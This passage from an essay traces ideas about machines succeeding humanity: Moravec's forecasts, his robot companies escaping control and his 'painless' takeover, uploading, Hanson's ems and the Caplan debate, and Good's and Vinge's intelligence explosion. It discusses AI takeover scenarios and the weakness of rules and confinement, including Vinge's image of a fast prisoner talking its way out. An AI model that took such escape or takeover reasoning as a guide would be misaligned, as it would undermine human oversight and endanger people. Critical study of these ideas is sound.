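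Moravec's memory of his 1988 forecast differs from the book. In *Mind Children* he wrote that, if the trend continued, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would by 2030. In 2004 he recalled a $10,000 computer and a range of dates, and left out the supercomputer. His recollection makes him seem to have changed his mind more by 1999. By that account, the 1999 forecast required a hundred times more computation per dollar than the 1988 one, with ten times the power at a tenth of the price, but by the book's figures it required only ten times more. Either way, the date hardly moved, because he had found that prices were falling faster than before.

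In both 1988 and 1999, Moravec allowed roughly ten years after a cheap enough computer became available for people to turn it into a working robot. In 1988 he expected a robot colleague in about half a century, or the late 2030s, with reasoning far better than a person's and senses and movements about as good. In 1999 he expected "a freely moving machine with the intellectual capabilities of a human being" by 2040. The often-quoted date of 2028 comes from adding forty years to 1988, and readers of *Mind Children* still disagree over whether he meant it as the date for a thinking machine or only for the hardware.

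Moravec also had to explain why AI had made so little progress while computers improved so much. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990. Yet an AI researcher's program still ran at about a million operations a second in 1990, he wrote, because funding shrank, more groups shared it, and those groups used the gains to buy cheaper machines rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, and robots soon drove across the United States and found their own way around office corridors.

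Hanson was interested but not convinced. Moravec's examples came from chess, speech, handwriting and vision, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had instead chosen problems that seemed to need more knowledge, which faster chips would not necessarily help solve. Moravec replied that McCarthy and others had made a "giant mistake" in trying to build intelligence from only the conscious surface of human thought. Most human thought is unconscious, he said, and requires both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether gathering that knowledge would speed up along with the hardware.

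Moravec answered with a small model of 1,000 researchers, who each cost $100,000 a year and have a computer that costs the same. If they start with 10⁸ operations a second and need 10¹⁴, and prices halve every year, their computers will be powerful enough in year 20. If their employer keeps only the ten best researchers and spends the savings on supercomputers, those ten will have enough computing power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in that time, since many of them depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". This is a considerable concession, because it means a price chart gives only the earliest date at which human-level AI becomes affordable, and the real date also depends on how many people are looking for the right programs.

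Moravec was confident that engineers would find them because evolution had. By his estimate, natural intelligence took no more than about 10¹⁸ survival experiments, including failures, and engineers had already repeated much of that work. This is the previous section's evolutionary argument with an estimate added. It shows that blind search can succeed, but engineers can run far fewer than 10¹⁸ experiments, so Moravec had to assume that their search wastes much less effort than evolution's.

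### Moravec's paradox

Computers beat people at arithmetic decades before they could recognise a chair or walk around it. This puzzled experts for years because arithmetic seems to require more intelligence. The puzzle is now called Moravec's paradox, and Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for it.

Animals that could not find food or escape predators left no descendants, so hundreds of millions of years of selection refined the parts of the brain that see and move. Arithmetic made no difference to survival. People do it with a brain that evolved for other purposes, visualising numbers as complicated shapes and writing them down. Moravec estimated that a person uses hundreds of billions of neurons to do in minutes what a few hundred, suitably rewired, could do in milliseconds. Seeing feels easier than arithmetic because the brain is much better at it, so a task's difficulty for people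 is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

In his 1998 paper Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computers to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memory were in the lowlands, which the water covered around 1950. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, which the water was just reaching. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the high peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century.

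The paradox is also an argument against McCarthy. If seeing and moving make up most of what a brain does, then programs that prove theorems reproduce only a small and recent part of it, and their success on slow computers shows little about the rest. Moravec's ranking of skills in the landscape is less secure than his explanation for it. He ranked skills by how long evolution had worked on them, which predicts the order in which machines will acquire them only if engineers have to repeat evolution's work. A robot that learned social interaction from examples, for instance, might become good at it while its hands were still clumsy.

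### Lizard, mouse, monkey, human

Moravec expected robots to develop through the same stages as animals had, about ten million times faster. He had outlined this progression by July 1991, when he compared the best robots of the day to simple invertebrates in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) and expected reptile-like machines after a thousandfold increase in computer power. His later versions have four generations of "universal" robots, so called because one machine could do many jobs by running different programs. The dates below are those he gave Platt, and the computing power figures come from his article in Scientific American.

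Moravec expected the market to pay for each step. He had watched small companies build working robots but fail to sell them. Customers returned robots that got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, even after a month without trouble, and no cleaning firm could afford an expert to reprogram a route. He thought a robot that ran for six months without a mishap would sell, and that this needed about a billion operations a second, the power of a guppy's brain. He planned to start with a basketball-sized "navigation head" that owners could fit to existing forklift trucks and floor cleaners, followed by small robot vacuum cleaners for the home. The profits would pay for arms, better sensors and bigger computers.

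Around 2010 this would lead to a robot with the mind of a lizard, running at 5 billion operations a second. It could do almost any simple chore, but only as programmed, and would handle unexpected events badly or not at all.

The mouse-like robot of about 2020, running at 100 billion operations a second, would have the conditioning programs already described. Suppose its program for clearing a table lets it grasp a cup from above or below. The conditioning programs give it a positive signal when it finishes quickly and a negative one when it breaks something. If gripping from above breaks more cups, the robot gradually stops doing it. Moravec told Platt that these signals would "actually shape its character".

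Moravec predicted that by 2030 a robot with the mind of a monkey, running at 5 trillion operations a second, could practice a job in simulation before doing it. The simulation would include the house, the people in it and the robot itself. Thousands of programmers would have to build the simulator, and robots at work would gather the facts for it. If asked why there are candles on the table, the robot could consult the simulation and reply that it put them there because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner.

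Moravec expected the human-level robot of about 2040, running at 100 trillion operations a second, to add reasoning. It would combine the monkey-level machine with much improved versions of the theorem provers and expert systems of his day. Reasoning, which McCarthy's generation had tackled first, would therefore come last, built on perception and learning.

In his 1998 paper, Moravec noted that as robot programs grew to tens of millions of bytes, most of their content came from examples rather than from programmers. Supercomputers perhaps a thousand times more powerful than a robot's own computer would train his robots "under careful human supervision", and the factory would copy the results into every robot sold. AI companies now train their models in much the same way. But Moravec did not expect neural networks to do the learning. He told his critics that methods designed for particular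 situations seemed much better for robots, because the brain has to work with very slow components and a computer does not.

### Companies without people

Moravec told Platt that by about 2040 robots would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would automate assembly lines first, then bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management. Eventually, some companies would have no human employees or investors.

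People would then need another source of income, so Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and paying everyone a pension. In his interview with Blair, he suggested starting with the existing American social security system. As automation pushed people out of work, the government would lower the retirement age, one age group at a time, until retirement began at birth. A robot company that settled in a poor country would owe taxes to the people who lived there, under international rules if the country could not enforce its own. Moravec said he favoured redistribution despite his "free-market reflexes", because there is no point in paying people to work harder when even their best work cannot compete with a machine's.

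The arrangement depends on the motives that engineers program into the machines. A robot company would obey the law and pay its taxes because its program compels it to, and a household robot would look after its owner because its designers chose which events it finds rewarding. The laws that humans wrote for these companies would be, in Moravec's words, "the most important thing humanity ever does". They would include antitrust rules to break up dangerously large companies. Law-abiding companies would also have orders to suppress any "rogue" by economic or physical means.

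Platt objected that the same programs would make companies compete, so they would look for loopholes, as human companies do. Moravec answered that "some kind of malfunction" might produce a rogue. But a company that finds a loophole is pursuing its programmed goal in a way that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee, which is not a malfunction. Platt said that a second set of rules to catch companies that broke the first still looked unstable, and Moravec agreed that "it is unstable".

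In Moravec's own story, robots escape human control through a bankruptcy, without a rebellion or a programming error. Robot companies would want cheap energy and materials, and would find both in the asteroid belt, where there is no air to pollute and nobody to disturb. A small colony of robots could build everything it needed there, including more robots. While the parent company on Earth supervised them, its laws would still apply. Then a parent company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space with nobody in charge. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife."

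From that point, what the robots wanted would depend on which of them survived and multiplied. They would compete for matter and sunlight, but seldom by fighting, since "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". Those that packed the most thought into the least material would do best, and in time the colony would turn everything around it into computing machinery and expand towards Earth. Moravec did not think humanity would last long after that, and he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He thought the machines would be interested in people as their ancestors and might even re-create them in simulation.

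Moravec's peaceful picture needed two accounts of machine motives. He expected robots on Earth to be kind because engineers would make them so. Competition would shape the robots in space, but he still expected some of the original kindness to survive, much as children resemble their parents. Platt found the belief sincere, "almost as if it's an article of faith". But competition preserves a trait only if it helps its owner compete, or at least hinders it very little. An interest in one's ancestors might survive on those terms. Leaving those ancestors a planet's matter and sunlight would mean giving up resources useful in competition, and Moravec did not expect the machines to do so.

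### Weizenbaum's charge

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, became one of AI's fiercest critics. According to Moravec's CV, the two men debated artificial intelligence and ethics at Villanova University on 20 February 1990. Platt reports that Weizenbaum considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum also accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity", a phrase that borrows the Nazis' name for the murder of Europe's Jews.

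In *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, an interview first published in German in 2000, Pörksen asked Weizenbaum to justify the comparison. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936, said he was attacking an idea of what a human being is and did not think Moravec was a Nazi. He argued that calling the brain "nothing more than" a machine made of meat destroys reverence for people and makes their disappearance seem bearable, much as calling Jews vermin had made it easier for the Nazis to kill them. He also thought Nazism and Moravec's book shared the fantasy of creating a perfect new man, whatever the consequences. Pörksen objected that people have always borrowed metaphors from machines, and that nobody is helpless against a metaphor. Weizenbaum replied that he objected to such comparisons only when someone claimed they were the whole truth.

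Weizenbaum thought machines of that kind were many generations away, if they were possible at all, and he refused to argue about feasibility because it was "a losing game". He thought the harm lay in what people would come to think of one another in the meantime, so his argument does not depend on whether the robots will work. He supported this claim about human behaviour with a single, terrible historical case, in which the people who used the metaphor already hated their victims, whereas Moravec's writing shows no such hatred.

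When Platt said that the machines would eventually bring about humanity's demise, Moravec gave his best-known answer: "But I don't consider it a demise." The robots would be "a continuation of us", he said, and would no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. This answers the accusation only if robots are humanity's children in the sense that matters, which a later section discusses. Parents also usually die of old age, whereas in Moravec's story the machines want the planet while people are still living on it.

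Platt asked what would become of people who did not want any of this. Moravec first said that "they'll get used to it!", and then that the free market would leave everyone a choice. People could decide whether to buy a cleaning robot, whether to replace it with one that learns, and later whether to buy one that claims to be conscious. He thought they would say yes each time. But that choice covers only the robots people take into their homes, and nobody on Earth would get to decide whether a bankrupt company's machines went on multiplying in the asteroid belt.

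## Copied minds: uploading, merging and the age of em

Moravec envisioned a comfortable retirement for humanity in the machine age, but he did not want it for himself. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) complained that a long life loses much of its point if people spend it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines" while the machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He proposed that people become machines themselves. This would change the nature of succession, because the successors would be human beings in another form, or would at least remember having been human.

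### One layer at a time

Moravec argued that the mind had to leave the brain because two less drastic options would not be enough. Genetic engineering would still produce a body of protein and a brain of neurons, which switch fewer than a thousand times a second, so an improved human would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". Moving a living brain into a robot body would not make it any cleverer.

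In the operation he imagined, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon rests a hand containing microscopic instruments on the exposed brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements and a thorough understanding of how human brains are organised to write a program that models this layer, then runs it on a nearby computer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

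The patient then gets a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes override the living layer and feed the program's output to the rest of the brain. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and moves a fraction of a millimetre deeper. Eventually the skull is empty and the old body dies. The surgeon connects the computer to a new body, and the patient opens its eyes.

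The argument depends on the steps being small. Someone who has one thin layer of brain replaced with a working substitute seems to be the same person afterwards, and the same is true of the next layer. By this reasoning, anyone who thinks the patient has died by the end has to say when. But small steps can add up to a change that no single step makes, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time.

The button is also weak evidence. The surgeon has tuned each program to send the same signals as the tissue it replaces, and those signals control what the patient says, so the patient would report no difference whether or not their experience had changed. In 1992 the philosopher John Searle described a patient whose experience fades during such an operation while their mouth keeps giving normal answers. In 1995 the philosopher David Chalmers replied that it is hard to believe anyone could reason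 normally and be so wrong about their own experience.

In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec has the surgeon replace clumps of about 100 neurons instead of layers. He defends "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, much as a sentence is the same sentence in every book that contains it. He rejects "body identity", the view that a person is a particular piece of matter and a copy is therefore an impostor. On his view, a quick scan would preserve someone just as well as slow surgery. Two fresh copies would be a single person until their experiences diverged, so destroying one at once would kill nobody, but destroying it after a year would be murder.

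Yet the patients in *After Life* do not keep their patterns for long. They turn up a speed control and think a thousand times faster, so that a month seems to last about 83 years. They edit out boredom, enlarge their memories and exchange skills and recollections until they "remember mostly other people's experiences". By the standard of pattern identity, a person who has changed that much may no longer exist, so uploading might not keep people alive in the machine age.

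Uploading would not spare people the competition that Moravec expected among robots in space. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) judged uploaded people too dangerous to live among ordinary ones. Anyone who wanted a full conversion would give up the vote, a public income and the right to live on Earth, in return for enough money to set up home in space. There the "ex-humans" would meet robot companies whose parent firms had failed. Both would redesign themselves until their different origins hardly showed, and stronger neighbours would absorb those that fell behind.

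### Minsky's children

In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) reached a similar conclusion by thinking about medicine. He observed that better health care had raised the average lifespan but not the maximum, which seemed to stay near 115 years. Surgeons already replaced worn-out organs, but replacing a whole brain would lose the patient's knowledge. He therefore expected engineers to replace the brain part by part and improve it as they went.

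He thought they could ignore most of the detail. A brain in which every molecule mattered would not work in the first place, since cells are always making small mistakes. Evolved systems tolerate most of what goes on inside their components, so a replacement part only has to reproduce the effects that matter to the other parts. Minsky also had an answer to the sheer number of parts. A million tiny construction machines, each making a thousand parts a second, would build a trillion parts in

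10¹² ÷ (10⁶ × 10³) = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

Elsewhere in the essay he says the brain has a hundred trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. At one part per synapse, the job would still take only 28 hours. But he had no such machines, and his calculation leaves out the harder task of working out what each part should do.

Minsky suspected that a person's knowledge was small compared with all this machinery. The psychologist Thomas Landauer had reviewed experiments on memory and found that people never learned and retained more than about two bits a second for long. Twelve hours a day at that rate for a hundred years comes to

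2 × 43,200 × 365 × 100 ≈ 3.2 billion bits,

which would fit on a compact disc. The figure covers what people can recall in a test, though Minsky saw no reason why skills such as skiing should take much more. Since nobody knows how to find those bits in a brain, anyone copying a person would still have to copy the synapses.

Minsky ended his essay by asking "Will robots inherit the earth?" and answering "Yes, but they will be our children." He had already rejected talk of "us" and "them". Yet his essay covers two kinds of successor: patients who keep their memories and wishes as engineers gradually replace their brains, and newly built minds that have neither. Minsky asked what the new minds should know and who should choose their character. Calling both kinds children hides this difference. His audiences were also less eager than he was, and at least three quarters of the people he polled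 seemed to think human lives were already long enough.

### Kurzweil's merger

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known predictions of when people and machines would merge. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second on each connection. The result, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 200 times the figure Moravec was using by then. Like Moravec, he extended a chart of falling computer prices into the future. He expected machines to reach human level by 2029 and the distinction between humans and computers to be unclear by 2099.

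In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil kept 2029 and added 2045 as the date of the "singularity", when machine intelligence would so far exceed today's human intelligence that it would transform human life. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeats both dates, and a later section covers how they have held up. He expects that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to remote computers.

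Kurzweil argued that the biological part of a connected mind would stay about the same size while the artificial part kept growing. If the artificial part started with a hundredth of the brain's capacity and doubled every year, it would overtake the brain in the seventh year and be ten times larger in the tenth. By then the biological part would contribute little to the person's thinking, and its eventual death might not matter much.

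Kurzweil expects independent machines to reach human level before most people have merged with machines, so human-level machines and unmerged people would coexist for some years. His forecast that people will join the machines rather than lose to them assumes that humans still decide what happens in those years. It also assumes that a fast machine gains something from being attached to a slow brain, though the benefit to the person is clearer than the benefit to the machine.

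### Moving a mind without understanding it

Hanson reversed the order and made copied brains the first human-level machines. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, drew on nine years as an AI researcher, which had convinced him that designing intelligence might be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers could then become as powerful as brains long before anyone knew how to program them to think. Copying an existing mind would need three technologies:

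1. Cheap, fast computers. Hanson assumed that running a brain at normal speed would take 10¹⁵ instructions a second and about as many bits of memory.
2. A scan fine enough to identify each small unit of a particular brain, the state it is in and its connections to other units.
3. A model of each type of unit, which predicts how its state changes when signals reach it.

None of these is a theory of intelligence. Hanson compared the job with "porting" software, which means moving a program to a different kind of computer. A programmer could port a payroll program by translating its instructions one at a time, without knowing any tax law. Similarly, the makers of an em need not know how the scanned person recognises a cup. They need to understand only the brain's smallest parts, while Moravec's surgeon must thoroughly understand its organisation.

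Hanson was confident that good enough models of those parts must exist, because the physics and chemistry involved are local and a brain that keeps working through small disturbances cannot depend on every detail. He admitted that the models might be hard to find, and expected early copies to go mad if the models got something like the hormonal control of emotion wrong. The payroll programmer has a manual for the old computer's language, but scientists have to write the brain's manual themselves, and they might discover an omission only when a copy cannot sleep or has stopped caring about anything.

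He also expected emulation to come first partly because ordinary software was progressing slowly. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, he described asking researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had moved towards human ability in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The survey was informal, and the extrapolation assumes that future methods will be as slow as past ones.

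### What cheap copying would change

A new human worker takes about twenty years to raise and train. An em's copy starts work with all of the original's skills, so the number of workers could grow as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson imagined an em contract lawyer who is offered a loan to pay for a copy of herself. She agrees if she thinks the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living. If even a few capable lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they will keep making copies until pay falls to the lowest level that one of them will accept, and most contract lawyers might then be copies of the same woman.

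Copying would also change what the typical worker wants. Ems who disliked making copies would become a small minority, and lenders would look for people who valued life even when it was hard. If a job needed a copy that would probably run out of money and stop running within a day, some ems would see this as death, while others would see it as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. Hanson expected the second attitude to spread. Whoever decides which people to copy would strongly influence the population's motives, even though nobody programs an em's motives directly.

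People who stayed biological would lose their wages but could still gain, because total wealth would rise. Hanson advised them to own shares and property rather than rely on their ability to work. If governments had to act, he wanted them to tax ems rather than ban them. Delaying ems would let computers improve, so the eventual change would be more sudden and the first ems would have a bigger advantage. He thought a violent takeover unlikely if ems lived and traded among ordinary people. He compared ems to short people, who could kill all the tall people but have tall friends and might be the next targets.

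Hanson developed the scenario at length in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, and summarised it for MIT IDE, a research centre on the digital economy. In his scenario, most ems are copies of the few hundred most productive humans and typically run at 1,000 times human speed. They crowd into a few very dense cities and earn wages that barely cover the cost of running them. Most are "spurs", copies that work for a few hours and then end or retire. Humans also retire, and are collectively rich. The whole era may last only a year or two by the calendar, which is one or two thousand years at typical em speed. Hanson did not claim to know what would come next.

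Hanson assumed that the em economy would double every month. Over two years, those 24 doublings would make it about 17 million times larger. Econlib, where fellow economist Bryan Caplan published ten criticisms of the book in June 2016, quotes Hanson's reasoning. He argued that some 3D printers could already make half their own parts in three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could copy itself in about five weeks. He also noted that the step from farming to industry had multiplied the growth rate by a large factor, and supposed that the next step would do much the same.

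Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim", since zoning laws, scarce materials or one task that ems did badly could each slow the rest of the economy. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em* that similar obstacles had once delayed farming and industry without preventing them. That supports faster growth after some delay, but gives little reason to expect a doubling time of a month rather than a year. The argument also doesn't depend on copied brains, because any worker that factories could produce would have a similar effect.

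### Are ems people?

Caplan's main philosophical complaint on Econlib was that Hanson claimed to avoid the question of whether ems are conscious while quietly assuming that they are "just as human as you or me". His evidence was the book's focus on ems. Hanson calls them his readers' "descendants", a word Caplan thought almost everyone would reserve for biological humans. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan estimated that a neutral author would have given biological humans about half the book, whereas Hanson gave them about 2 percent.

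Hanson treated this as an objection to his language and emphasis. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he explained that a book applying social science to ems would be unreadable if it kept replacing "people" with a careful phrase about machines that act human. He defended writing little about humans on the grounds that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". Caplan found that bizarre, and pointed out in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that on Hanson's own account all of humanity becomes fabulously rich and idle almost overnight, with unknown effects on families, religion and politics. He argued that ignoring this makes sense only if ems are conscious.

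Neither man argued for his view of consciousness in this exchange. Hanson reported in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that Caplan does not think robots can be conscious, and Caplan asks in his own assessment, "why would mere simulations be conscious, anyway?" Hanson's forecasts about wages and cities require only that ems behave as the scanned people would, but calling ems "descendants", as he does, assumes that they are conscious. If they feel nothing, a world in which they replaced the last humans would have nobody in it, as in George Eliot's story of silent machines.

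The two economists also disagreed about who would get copied. Caplan expected employers to choose humble, uncomplaining workaholics and treat them as slaves, which would make most of Hanson's detail about em society wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages of his book. According to *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan judged them 80 percent wrong. Hanson calculated 63 percent from the same verdicts, or 31 percent after excluding those that depended on ems being like robots. He replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like robots. Caplan cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked fast under threat of death, as proof that terror can motivate even difficult work.

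*Caplan Debate Status* adds that early scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would be either volunteers who expected decent treatment or victims of murder. This is a fair reason to expect good treatment for the first ems, but a weaker one for the millionth copy, whose original may have agreed to conditions that nobody later kept.

Caplan thought the danger also depended on the ems' character. Docile ems would leave humans in charge, but human-like ems might not, because so many em generations would pass in one human year. If each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, he wrote on Econlib, the chance over a year would be around 40 percent. That matches about a hundred generations a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39). The 0.5 percent is only an illustration, but the calculation shows how an arrangement that seems safe over an em's lifetime could fail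 within months for humans. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

### Brain software against ordinary software

Emulation would matter less if ordinary software soon made ems obsolete. Hanson argued in *Can Human-Like Software Win?* that this is less obvious than it looks. Today a brain's "software" can run only on a brain, which hardly improves, while ordinary software runs on computers that keep getting cheaper. If a brain can do some task at a tenth of the cost, and the price of computing halves every two years, ordinary software will catch up in less than seven years even if its design never improves. Emulation would let both kinds of software run on the same machines, so which one won would depend on the quality of the software.

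In August 2017 Hanson polled his Twitter followers on how human-like software would fare against other kinds. Only about a quarter thought it would lose badly to the kinds of software people write now. Many others expected it to lose eventually to kinds not yet invented. Hanson thought this undercut the usual arguments that brain software is biased, hard to understand and hard to modify, since in his view those faults applied equally to familiar software. He concluded that his followers had no specific reason to expect brain software to lose and simply expected a lot of change.

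A poll of one economist's followers can't settle the matter, but a general expectation of new kinds of software still has some substance. Hanson himself listed an advantage that such software would lack, which is that human minds already fit the language, firms and laws that other humans have built. A commenter on his post argued that an employer who could edit ems would remove whatever a job didn't need, such as a help-line worker's tendency to take offence. The software that won out might then be descended from a human brain but not be much like a person.

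### How far emulation has got

Biologists published the wiring of a roundworm with 302 neurons in 1986. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. A map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in 2025. The largest mammal projects have mapped only fragments of a brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. A human brain has more than a million times that volume.

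A Moravec-style projection gives a rough date for a complete scan of a human brain. From the worm to the 2024 fly, the number of neurons in the largest complete brain map doubled about nine times in 38 years, or once every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 620,000 times as many as the fly's, which is about 19 more doublings. At the old pace, those would take a little over 80 years, which puts the scan alone at roughly 2107. The trend is unreliable because it rests on two data points, and better software for tracing cells could speed things up a lot.

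A wiring map shows which cells connect to which, but gives only hints about how strongly each synapse acts. It leaves out how each cell responds to its inputs, how hormones and other chemicals alter that response, and how the connections change when the animal learns. Researchers have had the worm's wiring for four decades and still have no model that reproduces everything the worm does. Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in a model of the fly's brain the same simple response rule and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting food and grooming. Wiring evidently explains some simple behaviour. But an em of a particular person would need to reproduce what that individual had learned, which is much harder than reproducing a reflex shared by a whole species.

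*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, assesses whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer, for instance by providing many copies of trusted people. It argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work, and doubts that they would be more trustworthy. In its view, investing in them now would be worthwhile mainly if governments halted AI development worldwide long enough for emulation to catch up. This is one writer's estimate, but it is close to the opposite of what Hanson expected in 1994.

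Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, bet Hanson that AI built from scratch would arrive before ems. Barnett also posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus, where the 71 people who had answered by October 2024 gave Hanson a 3 percent chance of winning. They chose to answer and may share Barnett's outlook, but that probably doesn't fully explain such a low figure.

### A copy made from the outside

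Emulation appealed to Hanson because it did not require a theory of intelligence. Training a neural network does not require one either, and it needs no brain scanner or models of living cells. His long timetable for ordinary software assumed that programmers would keep building it up piece by piece. Because much of their training data is text written by people, neural networks have also acquired some of the fit with human language and institutions that he considered an advantage of brains.

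Some of his economics still applies to trained networks, because an owner can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. His account of em society depends much more on a human original. The lawyer accepts a loan because her copy would find life worth living, but no scanned person makes that choice when a company copies a network.

One of Moravec's alternatives to surgery is closer to what engineers have built. For readers who disliked the idea of an operation, *Dualism Through Reductionism* proposed surviving through a computer worn like a pair of glasses, which would watch its owner for decades and learn to anticipate every response. When the owner died, it would move into a robot body and take over their life. But Moravec defined a person as the process going on inside, and this machine learns mainly from what its owner does. It might fool the owner's friends on the telephone,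 as he expected, while running a completely different process.

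## Self-improving programs: how succession came to be seen as a danger

Moravec and Minsky called future machines our children, and Hanson's ems began as copies of people, so all three expected humanity's successors to inherit something human. A program that redesigns itself might inherit nothing, because each version would determine what the next one kept. Writers who took this possibility seriously came to see succession as a danger. Two of the most influential, I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had at first wanted such a machine built as soon as possible.

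### Good's explosion

Good, the statistician whose idea Clarke took up in 1968, had worked in Turing's codebreaking team during the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
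2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine will do it better than people do.
3. It can therefore design a machine better than itself, which can design a better one again, and so on.
4. The result is an "intelligence explosion", which leaves human intelligence far behind.

People built the original machine as well as they could, so a better designer should be able to improve on it, unless no improvement is possible. Later progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and its first redesign adds 50. If each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, ten redesigns bring the score to 199.9, and further redesigns never take it past 200. If each redesign instead adds half of the current score, ten of them bring it to about 5,770. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but he gave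 no reason why the improvements should keep growing rather than shrink.

B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good's paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". Someone had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more to the world, and Good half seriously suggested a million times that for the machine, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might let humanity survive indefinitely or make it redundant. It would be the last invention people needed to make if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but Good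 did not explain what would make it docile. According to James Barrat's 2013 book *Our Final Invention*, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction".

Retellings of Good's argument usually leave out the machine's design. Good assumed it would contain a very large artificial neural net, because he doubted that an ordinary computer could match the recall of the brain, which does so much in parallel. An instructor would teach it by reward and punishment, like Turing's child machine, and the net might learn what words mean without anyone first solving the theory of meaning. In the training rule he sketched, each connection would have one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection that helped to switch a unit on or off would have a small chance of moving up a step, and one that had gone unused for a period would have a small chance of moving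 down. The intelligence explosion was therefore first predicted for a machine that learns, though Good declined to guess how the later machines would work.

### Vinge's window and Joy's alarm

The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) helped make Good's argument famous in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, but his quotation from Good's conclusions stops two sentences before Good mentions the neural net. Vinge wrote that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". He gave calendar years because Charles Platt, who later interviewed Moravec, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising that such things would happen within thirty years.

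Vinge listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. Engineers might build a superhuman computer, a large network might "wake up" together with its users, people might work so closely with computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. The first three depend largely on better hardware, and he took his dates from the same hardware trend as Moravec. He also wrote that if single neurons compute far more than most people believed, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up."

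Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are "the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, had proposed confining such machines or building rules into them, and Vinge rejected both ideas. Against confinement, he asked readers to imagine being held prisoner by jailers who thought a million times more slowly. One day for the jailers would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, which is plenty of time to devise helpful advice that would also lead to the prisoner's escape. But greater speed gives the prisoner only more time to think. Vinge himself doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight, and a fast prisoner who sees little of the outside world may not learn enough to escape.

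His objection to rules is better. Rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable, so competing firms and armies would choose less restricted ones. This claim is about the people who build the machines, and it applies to any design.

Vinge had hoped that enhancing people would be safer than building AI, but he became unsure. Millions of years of deadly competition have shaped human beings, and he thought a mind built from scratch might be much kinder. Even so, the best outcome he could imagine was that people would "become their own successors".

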